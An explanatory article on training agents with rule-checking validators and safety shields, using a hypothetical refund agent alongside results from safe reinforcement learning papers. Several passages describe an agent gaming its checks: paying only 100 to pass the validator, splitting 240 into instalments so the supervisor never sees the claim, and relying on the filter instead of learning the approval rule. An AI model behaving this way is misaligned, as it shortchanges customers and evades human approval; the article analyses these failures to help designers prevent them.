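# Training an agent on the rejections of a rule-checking validator

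## The agent, the validator and the hard constraint

A validator is a fixed program that checks each action a software agent proposes against written rules and accepts or rejects it. The same action in the same situation always gets the same verdict. Researchers also call such a program a shield, a safety filter, a verifier or a rule engine. Developers can use it to stop forbidden actions. Each rejection also records an action the agent tried to take, and developers can use these records to train the agent to propose fewer forbidden actions.

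The most important rules here are hard constraints, which must hold on every run, during training as well as in use, not just on average. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) contrasts this standard with two weaker ones. Under soft constraints, the agent may try any action and usually becomes safer with practice. Under probabilistic guarantees, a risk model screens the agent's actions but occasionally lets an unsafe one through.

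An agent that handles refund claims, for example, might be able to verify the customer's identity, pay an amount, ask a human supervisor for approval, or stop. It must not pay before verification, or pay more than 100 without approval. Obeying these rules is only part of its designers' underlying goal. They also want each customer to receive what the company owes, and neither rule requires this.

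### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, reduce it to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. The state describes the agent's situation, the action is what the agent chooses to do, and the reward is a number the environment returns afterwards. For the refund agent, the state is the claim record: the sum owed, whether the identity check succeeded, whether a supervisor approved, and what the company has paid so far. The reward might be 1 when the full sum reaches the customer and 0 at every other step.

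One claim, from opening to stop, is an episode. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, not at the next step, and the quantity that counts is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns each action a in state s a probability π(a | s). When the agent is a language model, the policy is the model, and training adjusts its weights.

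The state has to include everything from the past that still affects whether an action is allowed. Both refund rules need this because whether a payment is allowed depends on an earlier verification. If the state omits that verification, the validator can't check for it.

Many training methods work by policy gradient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of all of them as one product:

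change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

The right-hand factor is the direction in which to move the weights so that action a becomes more likely in state s. Ψ measures how well things went after the action. The action becomes more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Using the raw return as Ψ makes the updates noisy, because returns vary a lot from one attempt to the next, especially when the only rewards are 0 and 1. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the return expected from that state, and use the remainder, called the advantage, as Ψ. This makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average.

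Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them and still lose the game, so it should be rewarded only for winning. A rule such as "verify before paying" specifies how to do a task, so turning rejections into reward goes against this advice. The advice is not absolute, since the same chapter suggests negative rewards for a robot that bumps into things and for a robot arm that moves jerkily.

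### Comparing attempts at one task

The baseline has to come from somewhere. A common older method trains a second network to predict it, often one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The policy makes several attempts at the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

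advantage of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Group-relative training suits a validator well, since a verdict of 1 or 0 can serve directly as the reward. The developers sampled 64 attempts per question. After this training, the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

Two of its properties matter for rejections. First, in the basic version, every part of an attempt receives the same advantage. If the refund agent verifies a customer correctly and then proposes a forbidden payment, training penalizes the verification as well as the payment. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each step and credits each piece of text with the scores from its own step onward, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Second, if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage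 of zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Lambert describes one training recipe that discards such groups for this reason.

### One function, two jobs

In mathematical terms a validator is a function of state and action:

V(s, a) = 1 if the rules permit action a in state s, and 0 otherwise

Krasowski and colleagues define their safety function in this form. For the refund agent, V returns 1 for every action that isn't a payment. It returns 1 for a payment only if the record shows a successful identity check and either the amount is at most 100 or the record shows an approval.

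Suppose the company owes a customer 240. The agent verifies the customer and immediately proposes to pay 240. V returns 0 because the record contains no approval. If the agent had first asked the supervisor and received a yes, V would have returned 1 for the same payment.

The function does not determine what happens after it returns 0. A blocking validator runs before execution and stops the rejected action, so the 240 never leaves the account. A scoring validator lets the action happen and marks it as a violation for training, where the violation can incur a negative reward, called a rejection penalty. The computation is the same in both cases, so one program can do either job or both, depending on where developers call it and how they use the result.

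It is easy to run the two jobs together, and they come apart in both directions. A blocking validator whose verdicts never enter the training data keeps the money safe, but the agent may get no lesson beyond the fact that nothing happened. A scoring validator gives a clear lesson and cannot uphold a hard constraint, because the payment has already gone out when the mark appears. Hence the appeal of combining them. In experiments with a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that training went better when the agent also paid a penalty each time the safety function stepped in. (Developers can also use the validator earlier still, by masking: removing forbidden actions from the agent's choices before it chooses.)

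Either way, the validator is part of the environment. Sutton and Barto set the boundary between agent and environment by what the agent can control, not by what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it must not be able to change the computation at will. Likewise, the refund agent may know both rules in full.

### Errors on either side of the verdict

A validator makes a false rejection when it rejects an acceptable action. For example, if the supervisor approved the payment of 240 by telephone but nobody entered the approval in the record, the payment is legitimate but V still returns 0.

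Behaviour that the validator accepts and that fails the underlying goal is an accepted error, and it can arise in two quite different ways.

A missed violation occurs when the agent breaks a rule and the validator does not detect it. For example, the validator might read a field that shows an identity check took place, but not whether the customer passed it. The agent could then pay an impostor, breaking the first rule, and the validator would record no violation.

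In a compliant failure, the agent keeps every rule but misses the goal. Suppose the company owes the customer 240. The agent verifies the customer, pays 100 and stops, leaving the customer 140 short. The payment is not above 100, so it needs no approval, and V returns 1 at every step. The validator applied its rules correctly, but the rules do not cover underpayment.

The wording of a rule can decide which of the two has occurred. The agent might pay the 240 in instalments of 100, 100 and 40 without approval. If the written rule limits the total paid on a claim, the agent has broken it, and a program that checks only single payments has missed the violation. If the rule limits each payment separately, the agent has broken nothing, even though the company wanted the supervisor consulted and the supervisor never saw the claim.

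Better code or better records can fix a missed violation, but a compliant failure needs a new rule or a reward for something other than compliance. Krasowski and colleagues assume that no violations are missed. Their safety function overestimates what could go wrong, so it may reject safe actions but never accepts an unsafe one. That assumption makes a hard guarantee possible, but it doesn't prevent compliant failures, since paying too little is "safe" under the refund agent's rules.

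Suppose that, in group-relative training, the agent makes four attempts at the claim for 240. A blocking validator ends an attempt at its first rejection, and a supervisor approves when asked. The table compares a reward of 1 for an attempt without rejections with a reward of 1 for full payment.

| Attempt | Verdict | Customer receives | Advantage, reward for no rejections | Advantage, reward for full payment |
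|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify, ask for approval, pay 240, stop | accepted | 240 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Verify, pay 100, stop | accepted | 100 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Verify, pay 240 | rejected | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Pay 240 | rejected | 0 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If the validator's verdict is the only reward, training strengthens the underpayment as much as the correct refund. If the agent is instead rewarded only for full payment, training strengthens only the correct refund, but the underpayment gets the same reward as the two forbidden payments, so the agent learns nothing specific about the rules.

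This trouble is easy to overlook because the best-known successes of checking programs come from fields where passing the check is nearly the same as achieving the goal. Lambert gives the example of a program that compares a model's answer with 77, the sum of the primes below 20. Any answer that passes is correct, but a validator that passes a refund establishes only that the refund is permitted. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents' validators "can be exploited or overfitted". Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward while performance on the underlying goal falls.

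### Fifty-three rules for customer service

Real rule sets are similar to the refund agent's, but longer. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Its grader applies 53 deterministic hard rules. Some govern the order of events, such as requiring the customer to confirm a draft before anyone submits it. Others govern which tools the agent may use, or require the submitted fields to match the ones the customer confirmed. Seven language models each attempted all 120 tasks, and together they broke 35 of the 53 rules at least once.

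Most of these rules only score a run after it has ended, but the ban on direct submission can also block an action during the run. In the benchmark's normal mode, the surrounding software rejects any attempt by the agent to submit a case itself and logs the attempt, which counts against the run. In a second mode, the agent has the submission tools, so the submission goes through and is only recorded as a violation. For the model GPT-5.4, 25 of 120 runs passed every check in the first mode and 1 of 120 in the second. When Yu and colleagues left out the checks on submission itself, the second figure rose to 22, so most of the drop came from those checks. The number of violations a scoring validator records therefore depends heavily on which actions the designers make available to the agent.

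The results also indicate how much fixed rules can miss. Of the 840 runs, 582 achieved what the customer wanted, and 466 of those did so through a faulty process. The hard rules caught 137 of the 466. Only a second grader, a language model that read the transcripts for such things as misleading promises, failed the other 329. That grader is fallible, though an expert who reviewed 120 transcripts agreed with 83 of its 87 failing verdicts. (The researchers had used the same transcripts to tune it, so the figure may flatter it.)

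These 466 runs reached the right result through a broken process, which is the reverse of a compliant failure. Compliant failures were scarce, at least for GPT-5.4. In the normal mode, 26 of its runs passed all the process checks, and all but one of those also achieved the customer's aim. But Yu and colleagues were testing finished models, not training them on the benchmark's rules. An agent in training earns reward for acceptance itself, and a payment of 100 is one of the easiest ways to get it.

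Training the refund agent on its rejections therefore raises three questions. What does the agent learn from a rejection, beyond that one payment did not go through? Do the two rules hold while the agent is still learning, when it makes the most mistakes? And once the rejections have stopped, is the agent paying customers what the company owes them, or only making payments that pass the validator?

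## Safe exploration under hard constraints

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out what not to do by doing it. The refund agent, for example, becomes less likely to pay unverified customers after it has paid a few and earned less reward. A hard constraint forbids even the first of those payments, so the agent can't learn the constraint by violating it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) points out that an exploring agent needs outside knowledge to avoid every bad state. Much of the research since then concerns how much a validator's designers must know in advance and how strong a guarantee they get in return.

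### Three strengths of guarantee

An average-cost guarantee limits the expected number of violations per episode. A high-probability guarantee limits the chance that an episode contains any violation. A hard constraint requires an every-run guarantee, which reduces that chance to zero, including during training.

Most work uses the average-cost version. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Its formal name is the constrained Markov decision process, and it adds a cost c(s, a) to the usual reward. For a validator the natural cost is 1 − V(s, a), which is 1 for a forbidden action and 0 for any other. The agent must then find a policy that solves

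maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes and d is the cost budget. (Learning algorithms often subtract the cost from the reward, with a weight that they adjust during training.)

If γ is 1, the cost counts violations, and with d set to 0.01 the constraint allows 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 violations over a million episodes. A refund agent that makes 10,000 unverified payments in a million claims therefore satisfies the constraint exactly. Because the constraint limits only the average, the agent would also satisfy it by making a hundred bad payments on each of a hundred claims. The constraint also applies only to the policy that solves the problem, not to the policies the agent tries along the way.

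*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a hard constraint is the limiting case of a budget on average cost, reached when the budget is zero. Costs can't be negative, so they average zero only if violations have probability zero. But an algorithm that estimates costs from the agent's own episodes learns that an action is costly only after the agent has taken it, so the agent can still violate the constraint during training.

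A high-probability guarantee limits the probability that an episode contains any violation, so an episode with a hundred violations is treated the same as an episode with one. If that probability is 1 percent, about 10,000 episodes in a million can contain violations. To have a 95 percent chance of completing a million independent episodes without a violation, an agent needs a risk per episode of about one in twenty million.

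### Dead ends

The function V checks one action in one state. That isn't enough to keep an agent safe, because an action can break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Only going over the edge is a violation, but the car has to brake long before that, so a validator that first rejects an action in the last metre is too late to prevent the violation.

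In their water tank example, the tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out. To limit wear on the valve, the controller must keep each setting for at least three seconds. It can therefore open the valve safely only at 93 litres or below. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but with maximum inflow and no outflow, the tank would reach 100 litres three seconds later, and closing the valve sooner would break the three-second rule.

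The refund agent can get stuck too. Suppose the company lets it write to customers and adds a third rule that a payment must go out by the day the agent promised. Suppose the approval rule also covers the total paid on a claim, so the agent can't avoid it by paying in instalments. At six in the evening, the agent verifies a customer to whom the company owes 240 and writes that the money will arrive today. The supervisor who must approve the payment went home at five. A validator that checks each action on its own accepts the message because no rule forbids promises.

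After that, every option the agent has breaks a rule. Paying 240 violates the approval rule, and paying 100 breaks the promise. The supervisor won't answer before tomorrow, so if the agent stops or waits, it will miss the midnight deadline. A blocking validator can't prevent a violation by rejecting every action, because the deadline will still pass and doing nothing is itself a violation.

Avoiding such dead ends takes a controlled-invariant safe set. This is a set of states, none of them a violation, such that from each state in the set at least one action leads only to states in the set, whatever the environment does. An agent that starts inside and takes only such actions never leaves. The largest set of this kind is Ω*, and the actions worth calling safe are the ones that keep the agent in it:

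A_safe(s) = { a : every possible next state lies in Ω* }

Oh and colleagues prove that from a state outside Ω*, no policy can guarantee safety, even if the agent hasn't broken a rule yet.

When there are finitely many states, a program can find Ω* by working backwards. It starts with all states that aren't violations, deletes every state in which each action might lead out of the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. In the refund example, midnight with an unkept promise is a violation, so the program deletes the evening state with a promise of 240 and no approval. It then deletes the same state at noon, because the supervisor might say no or fail to reply. Eventually it deletes every state with a promise above 100 and no approval, and every state with a promise to a customer who might still fail the identity check. This gives the agent one more rule, that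 it must promise nothing before the identity check has succeeded and nothing above 100 before the approval is on record.

### Shields built from written rules

Alshiekh and colleagues automate this backward search. Designers write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". The method accepts only safety rules, whose violations can be detected after finitely many steps. "Never pay before verification" is a safety rule, but "Pay every customer eventually" isn't, because the agent never reaches a point where it has definitely broken it.

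A program turns the rules into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when the agent breaks a rule. Designers must also supply an abstraction, a coarse, finite description of everything the environment might do. The program combines the two into a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the abstraction allows. It then finds the states from which the agent can always avoid the error. The resulting shield permits exactly the actions that lead to these states. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and the program built its shield in less than a second.

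The shield's guarantee holds on every run, during and after training, whichever learning algorithm the agent uses. The shield also interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could force a violation afterwards. Both properties depend on the abstraction being correct. If the environment does something outside it, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. For example, if the abstraction of the refund business omits that a supervisor can withdraw an approval, the guarantee lapses when one does, and the shield gives no warning.

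The abstraction can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rules. Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent to play the submarine game Seaquest from screen images, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers aboard. The shielded agent scored as well as the unshielded one and broke neither of the two rules. A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

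*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) still treats this design as the standard for absolute safety. The main drawback it identifies is that a classical shield blocks any action that might eventually lead to a violation, however small the chance. In an uncertain world, that may be most actions. For example, the shield would stop the refund agent from promising 240 today, even if the supervisor has never failed to reply.

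### Shields that tolerate some risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, loosened the test. Their shield calculates, for each action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. It then permits an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

With δ at 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. If some action carries no risk, the test blocks every risky one for any positive δ, so adjusting δ within that range would not help a refund agent that can always decline to make a promise. Designers need a probabilistic model of whatever affects safety, including the behaviour of other agents, which Jansen and colleagues learned from observation.

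In a Pac-Man experiment, the shield checked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84 percent of its training games with the shield and 4 percent without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its score. The ghosts could encircle Pac-Man over more than ten steps, and the shield did not check far enough ahead to detect this.

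This shield does not limit the total risk. Heck and colleagues show that two actions can each pass the test but together push the probability of a violation above the permitted level. Jansen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could break the rules with high probability.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.05 and an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. The agent must choose in advance how much budget it will have in each state. It might choose 0.02 and 0.08, which average 0.05, provided neither figure is below the lowest risk achievable from that state. Every policy the agent can learn under this shield keeps the probability of a violation within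 the original bound, both during and after training. If the risk figures are exact, the best of these policies is also the best of all policies that respect the bound. The designers must know the transition probabilities that affect safety. In six simulated environments, with bounds from 0.1 to 5 percent, the shielded agents stayed within the bound throughout.

Heck and colleagues prove that no ordinary shield can both enforce a probability bound and allow every safe policy. In essence, their example has chance send the agent into one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The probability of death may not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the bound, while a policy that takes it in both dies for certain. But the shield's decision can depend only on the room the agent has entered. If it permits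 the fatal action in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks the action in either, it interferes with a policy that met the bound. A risk budget avoids the problem because the agent has to commit to a level of risk for each room, such as 1 for one and 0 for the other, before chance picks the room.

Hard constraints, which tolerate no risk, are easier to enforce in one respect. Whether an action is safe doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in situations it didn't reach, so a classical shield can be both safe and as permissive as safety allows.

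### Filters for continuous systems

Unlike refund claims, which move in steps, robots and cars have positions, speeds and angles that vary continuously. Control engineers build safety filters for them that usually replace a rejected action with a nearby acceptable one.

Reachability analysis applies the backward search to such systems. Engineers supply the equations of motion and a limit on outside disturbances, and a solver calculates the largest safe set. If the equations and the limit are right, the agent stays safe on every run. According to Oh and colleagues, however, exact solutions are infeasible beyond about six continuous dimensions, and researchers have used neural networks to approximate them since around 2019.

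Barrier functions need less computation but more ingenuity from the engineer, who must find a function that is positive inside a known safe set and zero at its edge. The filter then allows the function's value to fall by at most a fixed fraction per step. If the function is the distance to a wall and the fraction is 20 percent, a robot 10 metres away may come as close as 8 metres after one step, 6.4 after two and 5.12 after three, and it never touches the wall. The engineer must also know the dynamics and check that the robot can slow down fast enough. The guarantee again covers every run, but only within the set the engineer described, which may be much smaller than Ω*.

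At every step, a predictive filter looks for a short sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed one, breaks no constraint, and ends in a region already known to be safe. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a filter can increase violations. It tested a standard predictive filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with noise added to the controller's commands. In one test the cart violated its limits in 23 percent of steps without the filter and in 68 percent with it. At a higher noise level the filter's solver found no valid plan. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to the short planning horizon, which can let a system drift into states where it can no longer avoid a violation. The filter also planned with a linear approximation of the nonlinear cart, but that can't be the whole explanation,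 because it failed on a purely linear system as well.

They replaced it with a filter trained by reinforcement learning, which had no violations in any of their tests. They also derived a mathematical check that can certify that a system using such a filter will stay in the safe set if it starts there, whatever the controller proposes. The check covers only linear systems and requires the system's equations, although the filter can learn without them.

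*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended the learned approach to a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep clear of a person. In simulation, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 percent while walking and kept 97 percent of the reward it earned without a filter. This is impressive for such a complex machine, but the filter isn't a hard constraint, and Zhang and colleagues say their theory gives no guarantee for the version they deployed. The filter also learned from stored examples of unsafe states. With this kind of training, the bad experiences happen in a simulator, which is often appropriate.

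### Safe sets that grow with data

If the designers don't know enough to calculate a large safe set, they can start with a small one and let the agent widen it. SafeOpt, a 2015 method, assumes that safety changes smoothly from one choice to the next. It uses measurements inside the set to estimate the safety of untried choices just outside it, and adds a choice only if even the pessimistic end of its error bar is acceptable. Later methods apply the same idea to systems that move. Oh and colleagues observe that such methods generally need a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller, and that their guarantees hold with high probability rather than on every run.

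Newer shields use data in two ways. Heck and colleagues begin with a cautious shield and a known model, and use logs of the agent's behaviour to decide which risks to permit. The shield stays within the probability bound at every stage and grows more permissive until permitting any further policy would break the bound. Reaching that point can take a very large log. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the model is unknown. It gives each transition probability a range of possible values and requires safety under the worst values in the range. The ranges can come from samples, with a small chance that the true value lies outside.

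Suppose the supervisor answered all 3,000 of the refund agent's recorded approval requests the same day. With 95 percent confidence, the chance that a request gets no same-day answer is then below about one in a thousand. A shield that allows a small risk could start permitting promises. A hard constraint would still forbid them, because no finite record can bring that bound to zero. A guarantee that covers every run has to rest on something the environment cannot do. For example, the agent could rely on a payment system that cannot release money without a valid approval code.

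### What an agent can learn under a perfect filter

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that taking choices away from the agent, as all these devices do, need not make it perform worse in the end.

Let F be the set of failure states. The agent has to maximise its expected return subject to

Pr[sₜ is not in F, at any time t] = 1

A filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and gives back the action to carry out. Oh and colleagues call it perfect, or least restrictive, if two conditions hold in every state of Ω*:

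- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the agent proposes
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s)

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes a, the environment carries out φ(s, a), and the agent receives the reward for what was actually done. They assume that every episode starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, that a perfect filter exists, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. (There are also some technical conditions on the sets involved.)

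The theorem has three parts. The agent never leaves Ω*, however bad its policy is during training. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges in the filtered one. And if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the filter stays on.

The proof is short. Safety follows step by step: the agent starts in Ω*, and every action that gets through keeps it there. Convergence follows because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary environment with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards. For the third part, compare the equations that define the best achievable value V*(s) in the two problems, where s′ is the next state:

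filtered: V*(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

safe: V*(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the two maxima are the same. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, and the best values must therefore agree.

For the refund agent, φ might replace a forbidden payment with a request to the supervisor, or stop the attempt. Both satisfy the definition, as long as no promise is outstanding. The choice may affect how quickly the agent learns, but not the best return it can reach.

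Alshiekh and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under a shield, if the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield always replaces actions in the same way. Oh and colleagues add that the resulting behavior is as good as the best safe policy. Their theorem applies to the agent and the filter together in the limit of training, so it does not establish how the agent would behave without the filter or how quickly it would learn.

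They tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, or drive fast around a circle without crossing the wall. They used two filters. The value-based filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car stopped in time. Nothing else in these tasks moves, so a stopped car stays safe.

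Training with the rollout-based filter produced no violations in either task, over five runs each. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two unfiltered baselines: an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimization, a well-known method that trains the agent to keep violations within a set limit. Final returns under both filters matched or beat those of the baselines. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter also made learning much faster, probably because the unfiltered car wasted so many attempts hitting the wall.

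The count of zero collisions covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps. It excludes any collisions during the two million steps of simulation used earlier to train the fallback policy. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout-based filter rejects safe actions whenever the fallback policy is not good enough to stop the car afterwards. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem but do not test its central equality.

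### Whether filtering harms learning

Many researchers have thought that filters hold agents back. Jansen and colleagues warned that a shield may restrict exploration and lead to worse policies. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) argue that shields that only reject actions can prevent an agent from reaching the best policy, because the agent doesn't know the shield is overriding it. They describe a robot whose shortest route crosses a dangerous area. The policy keeps steering in and the shield keeps braking, so the two "continuously fight for control". In their experiments, returns varied widely until they added a penalty that gave the policy some information about safety.

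If the theorem's assumptions hold, this conflict over control between the agent and the shield shouldn't last. A proposal that the filter replaces with braking earns only the small reward for braking, so an agent that explores enough will find an alternative that the filter allows. But the assumptions don't hold in Goodall and Belardinelli's system, because the world model that the shield uses to predict danger and the backup policy it uses to brake are both still learning. The same proposal in the same place can pass early in training and fail later, so the agent faces a changing environment. Goodall and Belardinelli offer the conflict only as a hypothesis. It is a good argument against shields that change during training, but a much weaker one against filtering in general.

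Fixed, correct shields can still leave an agent with a poor policy after limited training. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, the shielded agent found the best path only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. It learned a worse path when it could propose only one action at a time or was penalized for rejections. In a task where the agent had to cross a bridge over lava, the 2025 risk-budget shield made learning considerably slower than it was for an unshielded agent. That comparison favors the unshielded agent, which learned quickly because it was free to ignore the lava.

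The theorem therefore holds for final performance, at least for a fixed filter that permits every safe action. The results on learning speed are mixed. A filter helps when unsafe attempts would mostly waste the agent's time, as in the circle task, but it can slow learning when the safe route is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a filter only after training can hurt performance, because the safe action closest to the proposed one isn't necessarily the one that earns the most reward later. An agent that trains with the filter on can adapt to it.

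### When the filter is wrong

Real validators aren't perfect, and the theorem's proof shows what each kind of error costs.

A filter may be too strict and permit only some of the safe actions. The proof still holds with the permitted actions in place of A_safe(s), as long as the filter always permits at least one action and the permitted actions never lead to a state where none is permitted. The agent stays safe, learning still converges, and the agent approaches the best policy that the filter permits. More training can't close any gap between that policy and the best safe one. For example, if the supervisor approves a claim for 240 only by telephone, the claim stays unpaid however long the agent trains.

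Sometimes no safe action exists. For example, a supervisor might withdraw an approval after the agent has promised the money. The theorem doesn't apply because the agent is outside Ω*, and a filter that only accepts or rejects would reject every action. Zhang and colleagues designed their filter to pick the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. When someone pushed the humanoid too hard for it to stay upright, it stopped balancing and fell away from the person. For the refund agent, the company would have to decide beforehand which rule the agent may break.

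A filter that misses violations does the most damage. It lets the agent take actions outside A_safe(s), and convergence then makes the problem worse, because the agent approaches the best policy over all the actions the filter allows. If an unsafe action earns more reward, that policy will use it. Suppose the approval rule limits the total paid on a claim, but the validator checks only single payments, and the agent is rewarded for full payment. Under the best policy, the agent asks the supervisor for approval and, if the supervisor refuses, pays the 240 in instalments.

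The value-based filter in Oh and colleagues' experiments also missed violations, and the number stayed low. But in those experiments an episode ended as soon as the car hit something, so the agent earned nothing from a missed violation, whereas in the refund case it earns the full reward.

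## What the learner is told after a rejection

When a blocking validator stops the refund agent from paying 240, the software usually does something else, such as asking the supervisor, paying a smaller sum or ending the attempt. Training must then attach a reward to the action the agent proposed, the action the software carried out, or both. The theorem of Oh and colleagues assumes that the agent learns from its own proposal, paired with the reward for the action the software carried out. Other choices keep the money just as safe during training, but they can teach the agent quite different habits.

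### Replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways to alter a rejected action before it takes effect. Action replacement swaps it for a permitted action that need not resemble it:

executed action = a if V(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise

The replacement function ψ looks only at the state. It either draws a permitted action at random or calls a failsafe, a fixed fallback such as braking. Action projection instead looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal:

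executed action = the â that minimises distance(a, â), subject to V(s, â) = 1

Projection needs a measure of distance. Steering angles have an obvious one, but refund claims don't. If distance means the difference between two amounts, the permitted payment closest to 240 is 100, so the filter itself produces the underpayment. The company wants the agent to ask the supervisor, but this measure can't include that action because it has no amount to compare.

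The two methods also give the agent different experience. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the permitted set, so much of the agent's experience comes from the edge and less from the interior. Random replacement spreads rejected proposals over the whole permitted set, which encourages exploration.

### Four records of one blocked payment

Suppose the agent has verified a customer whom the company owes 240, and proposes to pay the customer without approval. The validator rejects the payment, the replacement function sends the supervisor an approval request, and the supervisor approves it. No money has reached the customer yet, so the reward for this step is 0.

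Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record such a step for training. All four have the same state before the step (verified, no approval) and after it (verified, approved), but they differ in the action and the reward. The penalty of 0.2 is only an example.

| Record | Krasowski and colleagues' name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | naive | pay 240 | 0 |
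| Proposed action with penalty | adaption penalty | pay 240 | −0.2 |
| Executed action | safe action | ask the supervisor | 0 |
| Both | both | pay 240; ask the supervisor | −0.2; 0 |

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent earns 1 for paying the approved 240 at the next step. With the proposed-action record, proposing the unapproved payment is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Asking the supervisor is also worth 0.9, so the agent has no reason to learn to ask. It can propose the payment twice, and the replacement function will ask the supervisor in between. The customer gets the money and no rule is broken, but if the validator is removed, the first proposal goes through without approval.

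The penalty lowers the value of the unapproved proposal to 0.7, which makes asking the better choice. Ending the attempt after a rejection would also work without a penalty, because the proposal would then be worth 0. The choice of fallback can therefore determine whether the agent learns the rule or relies on the filter to enforce it.

The executed-action record correctly credits asking with 0.9 but omits the rejection. The agent gets no data on what an unapproved proposal leads to, so a neural network has to estimate its value from similar cases. The most similar ones are approved claims, where paying 240 earns 1 at once, so the estimate may well be too high. Recording both actions supplies the missing data, and Alshiekh and colleagues had already suggested it as a source of additional training information.

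### Learning from actions the policy did not choose

Whether the executed action is a suitable record depends on the learning algorithm. An off-policy algorithm can learn from data that another policy produced. It typically estimates the value of each action in each state, using records that show only the result of taking an action in a given state. Such a record is equally true whether the agent, the validator or a human chose the action.

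An on-policy algorithm needs data from the current policy. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by ∇ log π(a | s), and it averages correctly only if each action turns up as often as the policy would choose it. In that case

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = 0

where the sum runs over all actions. This identity is what lets trainers subtract a baseline without changing the average update. If a filter picks some of the recorded actions, the sum is no longer zero, and the policy drifts even when every action has the same advantage.

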